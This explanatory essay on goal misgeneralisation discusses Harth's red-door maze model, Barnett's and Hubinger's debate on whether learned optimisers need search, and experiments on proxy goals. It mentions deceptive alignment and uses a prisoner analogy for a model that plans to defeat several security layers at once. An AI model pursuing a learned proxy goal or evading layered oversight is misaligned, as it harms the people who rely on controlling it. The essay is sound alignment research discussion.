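Real training data rarely contain a regularity without exceptions, but the door-seeking model can do without many of its doors. In the worked maze with a door every 3 steps and dead ends of 20 cells, it visits 126 cells, while depth-first search for the exit visits 462 on average. If every second door is missing, the door search visits 189 cells and still wins easily. It loses only when the doors are very sparse. With no red door except the exit, it visits 692 cells. If a fraction $f$ of the training mazes are like that, the door search does less work on average as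 long as

$$126(1-f) + 692f < 462, \quad \text{or} \quad f < 0.59.$$

More than half of the training mazes could have no doors along the way. The exit must be red, however, because otherwise the last search would have nowhere to end. Looser regularities of this kind are common in real tasks. For example, a program that passes its tests is usually correct.

Stray doors also mislead the model less often than one might expect. In the worked maze, the door search checks only 84 of the 840 dead-end cells, so a stray door in any other cell has no effect. Of those 84 cells, 42 are nearer than the true door and 42 are equally far away. If the model picks each door equally often in a tie, one stray door in a random dead-end cell sends it the wrong way in 7.5% of mazes, or about 1 in 13. Whether this is enough to remove the proxy depends on the size of the penalty for each wrong turn.

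Developers often reward speed, but they don't usually reward the saving in computation that the doors provide. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, an agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.1 on every other move, so it scores 0.3 if it arrives in 8 moves. The penalty depends on the number of moves, not the computation behind them, so Harth's two models would score the same and the example would become much like the one with red paint.

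The last condition is partly normal practice. In those same mazes, the episode ends automatically when the agent reaches its goal, so the agent never needs to recognise that it has arrived. But this condition is also the easiest to break. A solver that uses the doors as subgoals and keeps the exit as its final goal is nearly as fast as one that pursues only the doors. It will get the higher score if there are even a few exceptions that make the door-only solver score very badly.

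The remaining condition is that the network can search. The experiments with transformers and Sokoban showed that some trained networks do. Harth's readers have mostly argued about whether the example needs this condition.

### Do the white cats show the same thing?

Several readers asked what the maze adds to Harth's first example, the program that learned to look for something white with four legs instead of a cat. Both models did well in training because of a feature that happened to accompany the right answer, and both go wrong when that feature no longer accompanies it.

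Harth accepts much of the comparison. In the post, Harth describes the cat problem as one of distributional robustness (how well a model copes when its data change), calls this close to inner alignment, and traces the failure in the maze to flawed feedback. When a reader pressed the point, Harth agreed that the two problems are not very different conceptually.

Another commenter thought that even this put too much blame on the data. A learning procedure with a bad initial bias toward some models over others can produce a badly misaligned model even from perfect feedback. Harth responded by adding to the post that misalignment can have other, more complicated causes. The maze doesn't illustrate those causes, since its door-seeking model would be entirely satisfactory if every maze it was used on resembled the training mazes.

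The most persistent reader redescribed the cat program to make it resemble the maze program. On this description, the cat program's outer goal is to check for a cat, and its inner goal is to divide the picture into patches of nearly uniform colour and look for one that is roughly white and has the right shape. Harth replied that the maze model runs a search, whereas the cat program only applies rules. Harth thinks this distinction matters because ideas such as deceptive alignment make sense only for a system that searches for actions that score well.

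The reader wasn't satisfied, because any set of rules needs a step-by-step algorithm to apply it, and one could probably describe that algorithm as a search. Conversely, one could describe breadth-first search as the rule "return the shortest path to the red door".

Harth then admitted not knowing whether there is a simple way to draw the line. A reader of another article, probably Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), had just asked the same question. The best criterion Harth had found was that the set of possible outputs is very large and contains harmful ones. Harth proposed this as a necessary condition for a system to be dangerous, and it works as one, but it doesn't separate mazes from cats because neither program meets it. The cat program can only answer yes or no, and none of the hundreds of routes the maze program can output is harmful.

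Harth also answered that competence may lie on a spectrum, with deceptive alignment becoming possible somewhere along it. The lack of a crisp definition would not prevent the dangerous behaviour. This is true, but it bases the argument on competence instead of search, so a reader could fairly ask why the maze example needs search.

A better reply is that, under the 2019 definition, an optimiser must search through "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar". The redescribed cat program goes through many patches of a picture, but a patch isn't an answer it could give. The maze program builds partial routes, drops most of them and outputs what is left. Calling this a rule doesn't change what happens inside the program. The definition therefore separates Harth's two examples, although it helps less with the network that fills in dead ends, which reaches a route without comparing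 routes.

Others treat search as a matter of degree. A comment in *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* measures it by the number of candidates a method evaluates. On realistic problems, A* typically evaluates millions. A person might evaluate a few dozen and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, computes the answer without trying any candidates. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* proposes drawing no line and including everything, even plain lookup tables, because simple strategies that don't search can also generalise in the wrong direction.

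### Barnett's case for leaving search out

Matthew Barnett, who designed the maze with keys and chests, made a similar argument before Harth's post appeared. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett objected that the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) leaves out clear cases of the failure the paper is about. An agent could collect keys by following a wall until it sees a key and then walking towards it. This would require no real search, but the agent would still collect useless keys in a maze with few chests.

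Barnett also doubted that people, the standard example of a learned optimiser, fit the definition. Barnett estimated that a person making a decision usually considers three or four options at most, after habits and rules of thumb have largely settled the matter. Barnett preferred the term *malign generalisation*, which covers any case where a system meets new conditions and produces an outcome so bad that total failure would have been better.

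A follow-up, *Malign generalization without internal search*, describes an agent that fails in this way. It controls a lunar lander, and in training the landing pad is always red. The real sign of a landing pad is a pair of flags, but the agent learns these rules instead:

| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
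| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander descends skilfully into the crater. More knowledge would not correct this, because the lander already locates the red ground accurately. It would not correct Harth's model either, because that model always locates the doors correctly.

A commenter on Barnett's first post distinguished three levels of generality. At the most general, a system goes wrong in some arbitrary way. At the most specific, it contains an explicit search, a model of the world and an explicit objective. At the intermediate level, the system's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal other than the one it was trained for, whatever its internal workings. The commenter wanted people to worry about the intermediate case, but thought most readers of the 2019 paper came away worried about the most specific one. One of the paper's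 authors largely agreed. This author saw the central claim as being that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it, and was happy to drop the claim that such systems are optimisers.

The maze experiments fit the intermediate description. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without mentioning search. They denied having demonstrated learned optimisers, but one of them later wrote that this depends on how "optimiser" is defined, and that one could reasonably call an agent an optimiser if it reliably solves mazes.

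Stronger evidence that talk of goals can be useful without any claim about search comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers put 108 agents in mazes with two objects and counted which object each agent reached first, using 276 pairs of objects. They then gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

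$$\sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. With scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs, they predicted which object an agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs, and were right 89.7% of the time. Nothing in training required the agents to be this consistent. The scores would work equally well for an agent that searches and for one that follows rules.

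### What a search adds

The opposing view is that a system without search can have the wrong goal but is unlikely to pursue it very far. Rules of thumb rest on patterns in the training data, so they become less reliable as conditions depart from those data. A system that plans can replace a rule that has stopped working. A comment on *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a spectrum from programs that repeat a memorised sequence of actions to programs that choose each action by working backwards from the desired outcome. Programs nearer the planning end can cope better with unfamiliar situations.

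Suppose three maze solvers have all learned the wrong target and head for red doors. The first has memorised the turns of its training mazes, so it fails if someone moves a wall. The second follows a wall until it sees a door. It copes with new mazes, but it can circle forever if the walls are not all connected. The third uses breadth-first search and finds a red door in any maze where it can reach one, so it will reach the wrong target in far more mazes than the other two.

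Security provides a more worrying case, and another commenter on Barnett's post illustrated it with prisoners. Carol would leave prison if she found the doors open, but she doesn't try to escape. If the prison has five layers of security and each is 90% reliable, the chance that all five fail her is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001.$$

Bob lives much like Carol but spends an hour a day planning his escape. The calculation doesn't apply to him, because he can look for a way to make all five layers fail together. Similarly, a model can be dangerous without searching all the time, so showing that it mostly follows habits would not be very reassuring.

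Hubinger gave a similar reply to the lunar lander example. He accepted that simple examples like it exist, but thought that a system needs optimisation to be robust enough to pose a serious risk. He said he was quite uncertain about this.

Barnett had anticipated the objection by imagining a more capable agent. Its outer layer is still a list of rules for different situations, but a rule can call on powerful procedures, such as one that proves theorems or finds the fastest route to Paris. If the outer layer misjudges the situation, it uses these procedures for the wrong thing, even though no individual search has the wrong objective. Hubinger considered this agent an ordinary optimiser whose objective depends on the situation. Barnett answered that one could describe any program as having an objective in this sense. For example, a calculator would maximise the probability of displaying whatever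 its code makes it display.

Barnett and Hubinger agreed that the purpose of their dispute was to find out whether researchers could read a model's objective from its internals. Barnett expected a tool that looks for a single explicit objective to fail on an agent made of rules. Hubinger thought a fixed list of conditions would be easy to read, and worried more about an agent whose objective changes in response to its own search, as people's goals seem to. The evidence from trained networks is closer to Barnett's view so far. The cheese-seeking agent's preference for the corner was spread over many components, and the Sokoban network represents only part of its objective explicitly.

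Barnett seems right that the failure doesn't require search. Hubinger's view is more plausible on how much harm the failure can do, which search does affect, although neither had experiments to test it. Harth's maze would still illustrate a wrong goal if its model followed rules instead of searching, but it would be a weaker warning about capable systems.

### Can varied data remove the proxy?

If bad training data caused the problem, better data should solve it. Adding black cats to the training data would correct the cat program, and adding mazes with misleading doors and unpainted exits would correct the maze program. This works when developers know which proxy to separate from the intended goal. In the coin and cheese games, agents learned the intended goal once there were enough exceptions, though in some games ordinary training needed exceptions in about one level in ten.

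Developers don't even have to know the proxy if they vary everything at random. Suppose 1,000 features could each serve as a proxy for the exit, and a maze generator varies them so that each one points the wrong way in half the mazes. After $m$ mazes, the expected number of features that have never been wrong is

$$\frac{1000}{2^m}.$$

With 20 mazes, that is about 0.001. A model needs many more than 20 examples to learn from the contradictions, but the number of possible proxies is not the main difficulty.

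The main difficulty is a feature that the generator never varies. If every exit is red, a million mazes contain no evidence about exits of other colours. The mazes differ only in ways that developers thought of or that the generator happens to produce. Even an adversary that searches for high-regret levels can use only levels it can select or build.

Variation in the training mazes can look thorough but have little effect. Adding a misleading door at random to every maze would change the model's route in only about 1 in 13 of them. Even with the doors along the way removed from half the mazes, searching for doors would still do better on average.

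The scores from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* suggest another way for a remedy to fall short. Suppose that an object's score is simply a value for its colour plus a value for its shape. An agent whose goal is a red cross then trains with a red ring as a distractor. The difference between the two scores is

$$(v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{cross}}) - (v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{ring}}) = v_{\text{cross}} - v_{\text{ring}}.$$

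When the cross and the ring are both red, valuing red doesn't help the agent choose between them. The agent has to learn to prefer crosses to rings, but nothing trains it to stop valuing red. For that, it needs mazes where the goal is another colour and something else is red. Likewise, adding misleading red doors to a maze with a red exit teaches a model that some red doors are bad, but not that an exit can be any colour.

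Designers may also guess wrongly about which feature an agent will use. In these experiments, shape tended to matter more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value of another, so an agent's categories may not match its designers'.

The timing of a correction also matters. The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained eight copies of each agent on different second goals, for 96 agents in total. The values learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened its value, and the agents learned much less about the new feature. If this carries over to other systems, a developer who discovers the red doors late can't rely on extra training with a new kind of exit. If the new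 exit is also red, that training may reinforce the proxy.

The same paper offers a way to predict which features an agent will value. It represents the agent by a small number of variables and simulates how training would change them. For a single goal $g$ without distractors, the simulation increases

$$J(\Pi) = \Pi(g \mid g, \mathbf{0}) + \tau\, h\big(\Pi(g \mid g, \mathbf{0})\big).$$

Here $\Pi(g \mid g, \mathbf{0})$ is the predicted probability that the agent reaches the goal instead of running out of time, an outcome written as $\mathbf{0}$. The function $h$ is largest when the two outcomes are equally likely, and $\tau$ sets its weight to allow for agents that pursue their goals imperfectly. The researchers report that the predictions were accurate, including for kinds of training sequence they hadn't used to fit the method.

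A designer could use such predictions to choose which variations to add before training a large model. But the method starts with a description of each object's colour and shape. The researchers knew that these features mattered because they had designed the mazes. The developers of a language model have no comparable list of relevant features.
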